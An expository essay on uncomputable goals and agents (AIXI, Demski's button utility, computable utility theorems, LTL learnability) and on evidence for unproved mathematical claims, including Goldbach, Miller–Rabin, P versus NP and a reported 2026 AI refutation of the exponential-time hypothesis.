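Suppose a robot is in a dark building with a finite number of rooms. Its wheels sometimes slip, so it knows only the probability that it is in each room. It wants a plan (a list of moves) that takes it to the exit with more than 90% probability. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves that no algorithm can determine, for every problem of this kind, whether such a plan exists.

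A computer can try longer and longer plans and calculate each one's chance of success, so it will eventually find a good enough plan if one exists. If none exists, the search may never end. This can happen even in a small building because the robot's probabilities can take infinitely many values. Roughly speaking, they can store as much information as a Turing machine's unlimited tape.

Madani and colleagues extended the result to a broad class of problems in which an agent acts for an infinite or indefinite time and has only probabilistic information about the state of its surroundings. Earlier results, which Leike and Hutter (2015) summarise in *On the Computability of AIXI*, show that both conditions are important.

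| What the agent can observe | How long it plans for | Difficulty of finding out how well it can do |
|---|---|---|
| The exact state of its surroundings | A fixed number of steps, or forever | Polynomial time |
| Uncertain clues about the state | A fixed number of steps | As hard as any problem in PSPACE |
| Uncertain clues about the state | Forever | Undecidable |

The result in the last row holds even if the agent discounts future rewards, but discounting makes approximate answers possible. Suppose the agent can earn between 0 and 1 at each step, and a reward loses 10% of its value for each step the agent has to wait. Everything it earns after the first 66 steps is worth less than 0.01 in total, so a computer can calculate the best achievable total to within 0.01 by looking 66 steps ahead. It can't always determine whether the best total is above some exact threshold, because if the two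 are equal, it may never find out. Without discounting, even approximating the best result is undecidable in general.

This approximation is computable but may not be tractable. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there are about 5 × 10³⁹ histories of 66 steps.

### An agent that considers every computable world

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a theoretical answer to how an agent with unlimited computing power should act in an unknown environment. At each step, AIXI takes an action, makes an observation and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It starts by giving a positive probability to every environment that a computer program could generate, generally a higher one if the program is simpler. These include environments whose program gets stuck, in which case the world ends. AIXI updates the probabilities as it learns, and always takes the action with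 the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

Leike and Hutter prove that no program can compute AIXI's actions. If one could, someone could use it to build an environment that gives no reward as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and the maximum reward forever once the agent does anything else. Because a computer could run this environment, AIXI would give it some probability at the start, such as one in a million.

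AIXI would keep getting no reward in the hostile environment, so its expected reward would eventually fall below a millionth of the maximum. But everything it had seen would fit the hostile environment perfectly, so it would still give that environment a probability of at least one in a million. Its expected reward from a different action would then be at least a millionth of the maximum, which is more than its expected reward from its best action. This is a contradiction, so the program can't exist.

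Some uncomputable functions are easier to approximate than others. A function is limit computable if a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually gets as close as you like to the right value, even if you can't tell when. The halting problem is limit computable because you can run a program, guess that it will run forever, and change your guess if it stops. Leike and Hutter argue that a theory of the perfect agent should be at least limit computable, because otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research. AIXI as Hutter first defined it doesn't meet this standard.

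One reason is that actions can tie. If two actions are equally good, AIXI may take either, but better and better estimates of their values may never show that they are equal. Leike and Hutter avoid this problem by letting the agent fall short of the best expected reward by up to a small amount ε. If ε is 0.01, for example, the agent can estimate each action's value to within 0.005 and take the one with the higher estimate.

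AIXI's original definition also counts only the rewards in histories that go on forever. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1 and then ends the world, while another earns 0.01 and leads to an endless world with no further rewards. Under this definition, AIXI chooses the second action, although the first earns a hundred times as much. To apply the definition, AIXI has to work out which worlds will never end, a problem similar to working out which programs will never halt. Leike and Hutter therefore changed the definition to count every reward the agent gets before the world ends.

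The table below shows the results for agents that discount future rewards but never stop caring about them.

| Agent | Best action | Action within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| One that knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI, counting every reward | Not computable | Limit computable |
| AIXI, counting only rewards in endless histories | Not limit computable, for some starting probabilities | Not limit computable, for some starting probabilities |

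An agent that settles for nearly the best action doesn't have to give up much. Leike and Hutter show that the shortfall ε can shrink towards zero over time, at any computable rate, without making the agent's actions harder to compute.

Even a nearly optimal AIXI can be uncomputable. Some starting probabilities give a lot of weight to an environment that offers a choice between a reward of 1/2 forever and a reward of 1 forever, but the larger reward is available only if a certain program halts. In one such case, an AIXI with a fixed lifetime has to solve the halting problem to get within 1/9 of the best expected reward. Limit computability doesn't solve this problem, because a program that has output the same action for a billion steps may still switch to another.

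All of these results measure AIXI's success by the probabilities it started with, which may be a poor guide to its actual environment. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, also from 2015, Leike and Hutter describe a limit-computable agent that keeps exploring. In any environment it considers, the average gap between its expected reward and the best possible one shrinks towards zero over time.

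### A button to press some day

The halting game needed someone who knew all the answers, but a bookmaker who didn't know them could offer a different game. If you say that a program runs forever, she pays you £1 immediately, but you have to pay her £2 if it ever stops. If you say that it will stop, she pays you £1 when it does. She can run this game on an ordinary computer, but if you correctly say that a program runs forever, no amount of waiting will confirm your final winnings.

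*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) discusses a simpler goal with this problem. You can press a button on any day. You get a utility of 10 if you ever press it and −10 if you never do. The day doesn't matter, so you can always put it off for another day, but if you put it off every day, you get −10.

The example is part of an argument against a view that Demski calls reductive utility. On this view, an agent's utility function gives a number to each complete physical description of the universe, and some algorithm can compute that number. The requirement that the function be computable rules out the button goal. It can seem harmless because an agent may seem to need to compute its utility function in order to use it, and because it is hard to see what it would mean for a computable agent to have uncomputable preferences.

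To prove this, we write each world as an infinite string of digits, with a 1 for every day you press the button and a 0 for every other day. A utility function U is computable if an algorithm can take any world w and any margin of error ε and, after finitely many steps, print a number within ε of U(w). The algorithm can read as many digits of w as it needs.

A computable utility function must be continuous, meaning that any world that agrees with w for long enough has nearly the same utility as w. When the algorithm prints its answer q for world w, it has only had time to read finitely many digits, which all lie within some first H days. If another world v is the same for those H days, the algorithm will go through the same steps for v and print the same q. Because q is within ε of both utilities,

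|U(w) − U(v)| ≤ |U(w) − q| + |q − U(v)| ≤ 2ε.

The button's utility function isn't continuous. The world where you never press the button and the world where you first press it on day H + 1 are the same for the first H days, but their utilities differ by 20, however large H is. If ε is 1, the algorithm would have to print a number within 1 of both −10 and 10, which is impossible.

The collector who wants a program that runs forever has a goal of the same kind, if we treat its utility as depending on the program's whole run. Two runs can be identical for a billion steps even if one later stops.

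Demski accepts that supporters of reductive utility may be glad to exclude the button goal, along with the paradox about putting off the button press. But if you think it is legitimate to want something to happen eventually without caring when, you need a theory that allows such preferences.

### Valuing events instead of worlds

Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In their theory, an agent assigns probabilities and values directly to events, such as "I press the button this week". An event needn't describe the whole universe. The agent may always be able to divide an event into more specific ones, in which case no event describes a complete world that a utility function could apply to.

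The agent's values do have to fit together. If A and B are events that can't both happen, the value of "A or B" must be the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities:

V(A or B) = [P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

For example, if pressing the button at some point is worth 10, never pressing it is worth −10, and both are equally likely, your situation as a whole is worth 0. You can calculate this without examining an infinite world.

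You can also update the value from day to day. Suppose you start out with a probability of 1/2 that you will never press the button, and 1/2ᵗ⁺¹ that you will press it for the first time on day t. That is 1/4 for day 1, 1/8 for day 2 and so on, which adds up to the other 1/2. If you haven't pressed it by the end of day n, the remaining days have a total probability of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. The probability that you will ever press it is now

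(1/2ⁿ⁺¹) / (1/2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1/2) = 1 / (1 + 2ⁿ).

If we call this probability p, your expected utility is 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

| Days without pressing | Probability that you will ever press the button | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6.0 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

All of these numbers are easy to compute, although the utility function isn't computable. An agent with these beliefs would also know what to do, because pressing the button now is worth 10, more than any number in the last column. The example shows only that an agent can have discontinuous preferences and still update its expectations consistently. Demski doesn't claim that it resolves the paradox about putting things off.

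### When a random program decides

In a review of the essay, Kosoy agrees that it would be more natural to define preferences in terms of the things an agent cares about than fundamental physics. But she thinks Jeffrey and Bolker's theory only hints at how to do this, since it doesn't specify a language for expressing events or how the agent should revise the events' values as it learns. She also doubts that the theory can handle uncomputable utility functions as easily as the example suggests. The calculation in the example worked because the probabilities for all the remaining days added up to a simple formula.

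Kosoy imagines that a random program presses the button instead. A coin toss determines each binary digit of the program, in a programming language where no complete program is the beginning of a longer one. If the program halts after n steps, it presses the button on day n. You can compute the probability of any history up to day n by running all the programs that could have halted by then. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts, which is Chaitin's constant, Ω, and is not computable.

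To see why, suppose you knew that the first three binary digits of Ω were 101, so that it lay between 0.625 and 0.75. You could run all possible programs side by side and add up the probabilities of those that had halted, until the total reached at least 0.625. A three-digit program has a probability of 1/8, or 0.125. If one still running ever halted, it would bring the total to at least 0.75, which is more than Ω, so you would know that it runs forever. In the same way, the first thousand digits of Ω would solve the halting problem for every program of up to a thousand digits. An algorithm that computed Ω to any desired accuracy would solve the halting problem for every program, so no such algorithm exists.

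The expected utility of the random program is 20Ω − 10, so it is also uncomputable. Waiting doesn't help, because after n days without a press, you know which programs can no longer press the button, but the probability that one of the others will press it still depends on Ω.

This is a strong objection to the idea that an agent can always calculate exact expectations for uncomputable goals, but it is less of a problem if the agent only needs reasonable estimates. Demski ultimately prefers a version based on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved statements, which requires only that nobody can exploit the agent's estimates too easily. An agent could then estimate Ω without being able to compute it. But Demski concedes that if such an agent benefited from waiting, it might put off pressing the button forever while believing it would eventually press it.

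Discontinuous goals can also leave an agent without a best policy. Suppose pressing the button for the first time on day t is worth 10 − 10/t, and never pressing it is still worth −10. Pressing it on day 10 is worth 9, and on day 100 it is worth 9.9. Pressing it a day later is always better, but an agent that keeps waiting never presses it and gets the worst result. If the utility function is continuous and the agent has finitely many options and observations each day, at least one best policy exists.

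Kosoy also asks whether we need uncomputable utility functions. She is sceptical of making a theory more general for its own sake, and points out that researchers are still far from thoroughly understanding agents with computable utility functions. The button example shows that a simple goal can be uncomputable, but it doesn't answer her question because it doesn't show that any agent we care about has such a goal.

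Someone who wants to keep the button goal could reply that an algorithm can still approximate its utility from below, since you can confirm that you have achieved the goal, even though you can never confirm that you have failed. The algorithm could assign a utility of −10 until the day you press the button and 10 from then on. These values are lower bounds that never fall and eventually reach the correct utility. An agent that can compute the probability of every finite history can likewise produce rising lower bounds on its expected utility.

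With the random program, the agent would run more and more programs for longer and longer, and add up the probabilities of those that had halted. Once the total passed 1/2, it would know that relying on the random program had a positive expected utility, and so was better than a guaranteed 0. But if Ω were less than 1/2, the agent could never learn from these totals, which are only lower bounds on Ω, that the guaranteed 0 was better.

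An agent may only need to know that a policy is good enough in order to act. But being able to confirm success doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. If the button were worth 10 − 10/t, an agent could confirm success, yet pressing it later would always be worth more. For some uncomputable goals, an agent can't confirm success at all. The collector can confirm failure but never success, and an agent that wanted to press the button on infinitely many days could confirm neither.

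### Preferences that a computer can list

In *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, Lopez-Wild (2025) asks when we can describe an agent as maximising the expected value of a computable utility function, if all we know is which gambles it prefers.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered this question for utility functions in general. They proved that an agent's preferences between gambles with known probabilities fit some utility function exactly when they satisfy three conditions:

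1. The agent can rank any two gambles, with ties allowed, and the rankings are consistent. If it likes Q at least as much as P, and R at least as much as Q, it likes R at least as much as P.
2. If the agent likes Q at least as much as P, it still does when both are mixed with the same chance of getting a third gamble R instead.
3. No gamble is infinitely better or worse than another. If Q ranks between P and R, some mixture of P and R is no better than Q, and some other mixture is no worse.

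The theorem establishes that a utility function exists, but not that an algorithm can find it. To get a computable one, Lopez-Wild strengthens the first condition in two ways. First, the preferences must be continuous: if the agent strictly prefers one gamble to another, a small enough change to either doesn't reverse this. Second, for every simple gamble (one with finitely many outcomes and fractions as probabilities), a computer must be able to list the gambles the agent strictly prefers to it, and those the agent likes strictly less. For more complicated gambles, the computer lists ranges that contain them. There can be infinitely many possible outcomes, such as the real numbers, provided a computer can approximate them by simpler ones.

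Lopez-Wild proves that, under these conditions, the agent maximises the expected value of a computable utility function, and that an algorithm can work out this function from the agent's preferences. The traveller, for example, likes Cardiff better than Bangkok and Bangkok better than Amsterdam. She prefers Bangkok to a lottery with a 70% chance of Cardiff and a 30% chance of Amsterdam, but prefers the lottery if the chance of Cardiff is 80%. She also prefers Bangkok at 74% and the lottery at 76%. From strict preferences like these, an algorithm can approximate Bangkok's utility of 3/4 as accurately as we like, even if no algorithm can confirm that she is exactly indifferent at 75%.

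Conversely, Lopez-Wild proves that an agent that maximises the expected value of a computable utility function satisfies all of these conditions if the set of outcomes is computably compact. Roughly, a set is computably compact if a computer can cover it with finitely many small regions and recognise when it has done so. He leaves open whether the result holds more generally.

The space of infinite strings of zeros and ones, like those that describe when you press the button, is computably compact. For goals about such strings, an agent therefore meets the conditions exactly when it has a computable utility function. The button goal fails the continuity condition because "press on day t" becomes more similar to "never press" as t grows, but you value the first at 10 for every t and the second at −10.

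The theorem assumes the continuity that Demski and Kosoy disagree about, so it doesn't settle their dispute. It does show what an economist or psychologist has to assume about people to compute a utility function from their choices. Lopez-Wild argues that most real agents, including humans, are probably computable, but a computable agent's preferences aren't necessarily continuous. For example, it could have the button goal and press the button today.

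The theorem also does not account for how long the computation takes, and it covers only gambles with known probabilities. Lopez-Wild notes that it therefore does not apply to elections and stock markets. For these, one would also have to infer the agent's probabilities from its choices, and he leaves open whether a computer can do this.

### Learning goals about the long run

Continuity also affects what an agent can learn by trial and error. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) studies agents that learn to act in an unknown environment and whose goals are written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with words for "next", "always" and "eventually". A robot's goal might be that a pole always stays upright, or that a car eventually reaches the top of a hill.

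Yang and colleagues studied when a learning agent can have a guarantee that is standard in learning theory. Under this guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's chance of success comes within ε of the best possible after an amount of practice that can be calculated from ε, δ and the number of states and actions in the environment. They proved that this is possible only for finitary goals, meaning goals for which a fixed number of steps always settles whether the agent has achieved them. "Reach the hilltop within 100 steps" is finitary, but "eventually reach the hilltop" isn't.

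The proof uses pairs of environments like this one. You are in a room with two levers. Each time you pull one, a door opens with probability p and you get out. Each time you pull the other, you fall through a trapdoor with probability p and never get out. Otherwise nothing happens. You can practise first, starting again whenever you like, but you don't know which lever is which.

However small p is, you will eventually get out with probability 1 if you keep pulling the right lever, and fall through the trapdoor with probability 1 if you keep pulling the wrong one. But if nothing happens during practice, you can only guess which lever is right. To have a probability of at least 1 − δ of learning a nearly optimal policy in both environments, you need at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) practice pulls. The table shows this number for δ = 10%.

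| Probability p that a pull has any effect | Practice pulls you need, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 16 |
| 1 in 100 | 161 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,609 |
| 1 in a million | about 1.6 million |

Because you don't know p, no fixed amount of practice is enough. If the goal were to get out within 100 steps, a tiny p wouldn't matter, since you would almost certainly fail whichever lever you pulled.

Yang and colleagues also tested existing learning algorithms on an environment like this, with values of p from 1 in 10 down to 1 in 1,000. The amount of practice the algorithms needed to succeed reliably rose steeply as p fell.

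More computing power wouldn't help here, because you lack information about the levers. But the obstacle is still closely related to computability. For a goal that you either achieve or don't, the utility function is continuous exactly when a fixed number of steps is always enough to settle whether you achieve it. The goals in temporal logic that an agent can learn with a guarantee are therefore exactly those with a computable utility function. So the reply that being able to confirm success may be enough doesn't hold for every goal, since you can confirm that you have got out of the room but aren't guaranteed to learn how to do it.

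Yang, Littman and Carbin proved in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) that an agent can learn any goal with a computable utility function, whether or not it is expressed in temporal logic. The learning algorithm first finds how many steps it needs to consider. It runs the program for the utility function on every possible history of one step, then two steps and so on, until the program always gives a sufficiently accurate answer without reading any later steps. This search always ends because the utility function is continuous and there are finitely many possibilities at each step. The agent can then use existing algorithms to learn how to do well over that number of steps.

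This result allows the learning to be impractical. The general method treats every history as a separate state, and an environment with ten states and four actions has about 5 × 10¹⁰⁵ histories of 66 steps. Much faster methods exist for simpler goals, such as discounted rewards.

Computability is sufficient for learning but not necessary. Yang and colleagues describe a utility function that is 0 for the infinite sequence abaabaaab…, in which the runs of a's keep getting longer, and 1 for every other sequence. This function isn't continuous, so it isn't computable. But in an environment with finitely many states, an agent that ignores its past has no chance of producing that sequence, so it gets a utility of 1 without learning anything. They know of no goal like this that researchers use.

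An algorithm can still learn a long-run goal with a weaker guarantee or extra help. If you know that p is at least 1 in 1,000, you can calculate how much practice is enough. An algorithm can also stop after a limited time and report a bound on how far its policy is from optimal, though in the worst case it can't give a meaningful bound.

Another approach is to change the goal. In 2017, Michael Littman and others proposed a version of temporal logic in which "eventually" can expire at each step with a fixed probability. For example, you might want to press the button before a deadline that has a 1% chance of arriving each day. If you press it on day t, your expected utility is 20 × 0.99ᵗ⁻¹ − 10. This utility is continuous, because if two worlds are the same for 299 days, their utilities differ by less than 1. Yang and colleagues proved that agents can learn all goals of this kind.

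But an agent with the new goal will sometimes make different choices. Suppose it can either press the button for certain in ten years, or toss a coin to decide whether to press it today or never. Under the original goal, waiting is worth 10 and the coin toss is worth 0. Under the new goal, the coin toss is still worth 0 but waiting is worth almost exactly −10, so the agent will toss the coin.

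## Evidence for mathematical claims that have no proof

An agent that can't prove a value-relevant fact may still have good evidence about it. In the bet on a number below 2⁴⁰, you could say "not prime" without doing any division, because only 3.7% of those numbers are prime. Mathematicians also believe many claims that nobody has proved, on grounds that range from very strong to nearly worthless.

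How strongly evidence supports a claim depends on how surprising it would be if the claim were false. In terms of odds,

odds that the claim is false = earlier odds × P(evidence if the claim is false) / P(evidence if it is true).

Suppose you test a claim about all whole numbers on a long run of them and find no exception. A true claim is certain to pass this test, so the strength of the evidence depends on how likely a false claim was to pass. If you started with even odds and a false claim had only a 1% chance of passing, the odds that the claim is false fall to 1 to 100. But the odds hardly change if that chance was 99%, even if you checked a quintillion numbers.

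### Treating primes as random

Tomás Oliveira e Silva, Siegfried Herzog and Silvio Pardi reported in 2014 that Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, holds for all even numbers up to 4 × 10¹⁸. No complete check has gone much further.

To judge this evidence, we need a rough idea of where an exception would be likely to appear. About one in ln n of the numbers near n are prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose each number is prime by chance, with this probability. There are 500,000 ways to split 1,000,000 into two whole numbers, and the chance that both are prime is about 1 in 191, so we should expect about 2,600 ways to write 1,000,000 as a sum of two primes, while the actual number is 5,402.

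This simple model also predicts about 2,600 ways to write 1,000,001 as a sum of two primes, but there are none. An odd number can be a sum of two primes only if one of them is 2, and 999,999 is divisible by 3. The model ignores the fact that every prime except 2 is odd. If we include that fact, the prediction for 1,000,001 becomes zero and the prediction for 1,000,000 rises to about 5,200, which is close to the true number.

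Even the cruder model predicts about a quadrillion ways to write an even number near 4 × 10¹⁸ as a sum of two primes. Under that model, the chance that such a number has none is about 1 in 10 to the power of 470 trillion, and the chance shrinks so fast for larger numbers that including all of them barely changes the total. If Goldbach's conjecture were false by chance, the exception would almost certainly be a small number, and people have checked the small numbers without finding one.

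Nobody should be that confident in the conjecture, though. If you think there is a one-in-a-million chance that some undiscovered structure in the primes produces an exception, then your estimate of the chance that the conjecture is false is also about one in a million, even though the model gives a much smaller number.

MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, discusses a similar example from Gödel, the claim that for every n above 1, at least one digit between the n-th and the n²-th decimal digits of π is not zero. Gödel thought that the probability of this claim approaches 1 as one checks it for larger n. The logician George Boolos wondered whether it made sense to ask at which n the probability would pass 0.999. If the digits behave like random ones, the answer is 2. Only the third digit lies between the second and the fourth, and it is a 1. The next case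 involves five digits, which would all be zero with probability 1 in 100,000, and later cases add almost nothing to the chance of a counterexample. But nobody has proved that the digits of π behave like random ones, so Boolos could reply that this answer only replaces doubt about the claim with doubt about the random model.

For some claims, one exception would produce many more. Mathematicians proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map on a plane. If one map had needed five, every larger map containing it would have needed five too. MacFie cites results of this type, under which nearly all sufficiently large maps are exceptions if any exception exists. Before the proof, colouring a few large random maps with four colours was therefore much better evidence for the claim than checking a few even numbers is for Goldbach's conjecture, although nobody knew how large the maps had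 to be.

### Long runs that misled

Carl Friedrich Gauss estimated the number of primes up to x by adding up the density 1/ln t for every t up to x. The result, the logarithmic integral or li(x), is accurate. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below 10¹², and li(10¹²) is larger by only 38,263. In every case anyone has calculated, the estimate is slightly too high, and Jan Büthe showed in 2015 that this holds up to 10¹⁹.

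John Littlewood proved in 1914 that the prime count overtakes li(x) infinitely often, though mathematicians expect this to happen for the first time only at about 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. His proof also explains why calculations showing the prime count below li(x) were such poor evidence that it always stays below. The swings that eventually carry the prime count past li(x) grow, relative to the usual gap, at about the rate of ln ln ln x, which is 1.3 at 10¹⁹ and still only 1.9 at 10³¹⁶. Checking every number up to 10¹⁹ therefore reveals very little about the swings' long-term behaviour.

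Mertens's conjecture is a similar case. It concerns a score for each whole number, which is 0 if the number is divisible by a square larger than 1. Otherwise the score is +1 if the number has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Franz Mertens conjectured in 1897 that the scores of the first n numbers always add up to something between −√n and √n, for n above 1. The first ten scores, for example, add up to −1, and √10 is about 3.2. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved in 1985 that exceptions exist, but nobody has found one, even though Greg Hurst extended the calculations to 10¹⁶ in 2016. The best upper bound for the first exception is e to the power 1.96 × 10¹⁹, a number with more than eight quintillion digits.

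Specialists had doubted the conjecture long before 1985. In 1942 Albert Ingham showed that it would require many exact numerical relations between the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which controls how the primes are spread out, and nobody knew of a reason for these relations to hold. His theoretical argument was better evidence than the calculations. For Goldbach's conjecture, the theoretical argument and the calculations agree, and according to the theory the chance of a counterexample falls quickly as numbers grow.

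### Ten rounds of the Miller–Rabin test

In these examples nobody can say exactly how likely a false claim was to survive. Some randomised tests come with a proven limit on that probability. The Miller–Rabin test for primes is the best-known one. To test an odd number n, a computer works only with remainders after division by n, and takes these steps:

1. Write n − 1 as 2ˢ × d, where d is odd.
2. Pick a random number a between 2 and n − 2, and calculate the remainder of aᵈ.
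3. Square the remainder s − 1 times, reducing to a remainder after each squaring.
4. Pass n if the first remainder is 1 or if n − 1 appears anywhere in the list. Otherwise declare n composite (not prime).

A prime always passes the test. If n is prime, then aⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, and the only remainders whose squares also leave a remainder of 1 are 1 and n − 1. So the list must either start with 1 or contain n − 1.

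For n = 561, n − 1 = 2⁴ × 35. If a = 2, dividing a³⁵, a⁷⁰, a¹⁴⁰ and a²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves remainders of 263, 166, 67 and 1. The first isn't 1 and none of them is 560, so 561 is composite. The square of 67 leaves a remainder of 1, which would be impossible if 561 were prime, because 67 is neither 1 nor 560. The test shows this without looking for the factors of 561, which are 3, 11 and 17.

Michael Rabin proved that any composite number passes a round with probability at most 1/4. If the computer picks a new value of a for each round, a composite passes ten rounds with probability at most 1/4¹⁰, or about one in a million. The chance that a number that has passed ten rounds is composite can be higher than this, because primes are rare. Among odd numbers with 1,024 binary digits, only about 1 in 355 is prime. Out of 355 million such numbers, about a million are prime, and all of these pass. Of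 the other 354 million, at most about 338 should pass on average. So the chance that a number that has passed is composite is at most about 338 in 1,000,338, or 3 in 10,000.

| Rounds passed | Chance that a composite would pass, at most | Chance that this number is composite, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99.7% |
| 5 | 1 in 1,024 | 26% |
| 10 | 1 in 1.05 million | 0.03% |
| 20 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 3 in 10 billion |

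The same ten rounds could leave you almost sure that the number is composite if it came from a list on which only one number in a billion is prime, because up to about 950 composites could pass the test for each prime that does. An opponent who hands you the number can affect these starting odds, but as long as you pick a at random, they can't raise a composite's chance of passing above 1/4 a round. If you always use the same values of a, they can choose a composite that passes with all of them. In 1995 François Arnault constructed a 397-digit composite that passes for every prime value of a below 307.

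When nobody has chosen the number to fool the test, the true figures are much lower than those in the table, because most composites fail nearly every round. Ivan Damgård, Peter Landrock and Carl Pomerance proved in 1993 that a random odd number of k binary digits that has passed one round is composite with probability below k² × 4^(2 − √k). For k = 1,024, this bound is less than one in a trillion.

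### How experts come to believe that P ≠ NP

Most of the evidence that P is not equal to NP comes from failed searches for a fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem. There are thousands of these problems, and a fast algorithm for any one of them would refute the claim. People in scheduling, chip design, biology and many other fields have looked for one for half a century, each with their own methods. No calculation can check instances of the claim or draw a random sample of possible algorithms.

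William Gasarch has polled researchers three times on whether P = NP. His latest poll, which Hemaspaandra published in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* in 2019, found that 88% of 124 respondents believed P ≠ NP, as did 99% of those known to have thought seriously about the problem. Much of the growth in that belief across the three polls, which *Guess Which Way?* (2024) presents as growing confidence, came from a drop in "don't know" answers. The last poll used an online form, and Gasarch suspects that people felt obliged to tick one of its boxes.

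| Poll | Believe P ≠ NP | Believe P = NP | Share for P ≠ NP among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 61% | 9% | 87% |
| 2012 | 83% | 9% | 91% |
| 2019 | 88% | 12% | 88% |

The respondents also know the same arguments and read each other's papers, so the 109 votes are far from independent evidence. The minority includes Donald Knuth, one of the most respected computer scientists. He points out that P = NP would only mean that a fast algorithm exists, and that people might never know what it is.

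Failure to find a fast algorithm is stronger evidence that none exists if someone would probably have found one by now. Lance Fortnow compares people who believe P = NP to people who think Elvis is alive. But he argues in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) that polynomial-time algorithms "can work in strange and mysterious ways". For example, to find out whether a network contains a large group of points that are all connected to each other, an algorithm might calculate numbers from the whole network and compare two of them, without searching for the group. Fortnow uses this to explain why P ≠ NP is so hard to prove. It also makes the failure to find a fast algorithm slightly weaker evidence, because people may not have tried the strangest ones.

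### A trusted assumption that may be false

The exponential-time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of making n statements true or false so as to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the statements. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least cⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above 1. Hundreds of papers rely on it to show that other problems have no fast solution.

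The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its AI systems had proved the exponential time hypothesis false. The proof describes an algorithm that runs faster than exponential time but slower than polynomial time, so it doesn't settle P versus NP. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, accepted a version with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic published a separate refutation hours after OpenAI's. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* noted at the end of October that nobody independent had yet validated OpenAI's proof, and that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT would examine it. Given the mechanical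 check, people need only confirm that the statement Lean accepted means what the paper claims. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Computational Complexity*, discuss the consequences, explicitly assuming that the proofs are correct.

If they are correct, one of the field's standard assumptions was false, yet attempts to refute it failed for 27 years. In an interview quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, Williams said he tried many times to refute a stronger version of the hypothesis and failed in "catastrophic and ridiculous" ways, but never came to believe it. Faster algorithms existed for similar problems, and he saw no good reason why this one should be different.

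A refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis should also make a consistent agent somewhat less sure that P ≠ NP. Suppose the agent was 80% sure of the hypothesis and gave P = NP a 2% chance. If P = NP, the hypothesis is false, so the whole 2% falls within the 20% chance that it is false. Once the agent is certain that the hypothesis is false, the chance that P = NP becomes 2/20, or 10%. This change is smaller if the agent trusted the hypothesis less to begin with.

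### Relying on unproved assumptions to keep secrets

People who use encryption act on mathematical claims that nobody has proved. In the RSA system, for instance, a public key contains the product of two secret primes, often with 1,024 binary digits each. Software usually picks these primes with the Miller–Rabin test. Anyone who can factor the product can read the messages. In 2020 a team factored a product of 829 binary digits, using many machines to do work that would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. Longer products are much harder to factor.

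Even if P ≠ NP, RSA could be unsafe, because factoring might still be easy, at least for most keys. Experts are far less sure that factoring is hard than that P ≠ NP. In Gasarch's poll, 62% thought factoring has no polynomial-time algorithm and 31% thought it has one. Peter Shor, who showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could factor in polynomial time, commented that he saw no reason why an ordinary computer shouldn't.

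It can be rational to use RSA without proof that it is secure, because RSA only has to resist practical attacks while the secret is worth stealing, and the alternative may be to send the message unprotected. A card payment needs protection for a few years at most. A diplomat's letter may need it for fifty years, and someone could store the encrypted letter today and decrypt it once someone finds a practical method.

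An agent that doubts an assumption can encrypt a message in two layers that rely on different problems, so that an attacker has to solve both. If each assumption has a 5% chance of failing in time to matter, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. If a single discovery would break both, the second layer adds little, so a result such as the refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis worries even people who never use the hypothesis directly. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), one of Williams's first questions to OpenAI was whether the result affected encryption, and the company had looked into it and was reasonably confident that it did not.

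### A bet on the consistency of set theory

With enough time, a computer could determine whether a number is prime, and somebody may yet prove or refute P ≠ NP. But an agent may also have to act on a claim that the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle, such as the claim that a machine that halts only if ZF is inconsistent will run forever.

These machines have become much smaller. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* explains that the 7,910-state machine tests a different statement because a machine that lists everything the axioms prove and stops at a contradiction seemed likely to need a huge number of states. Later programmers made the listing method work. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* gives 432 states as the record until October 2026. Four new records followed within two weeks, some with help from AI systems. The latest is a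 215-state machine that Vladimir Reshetnikov found on 21 October, and it comes with a formal verification in the proof checker Rocq.

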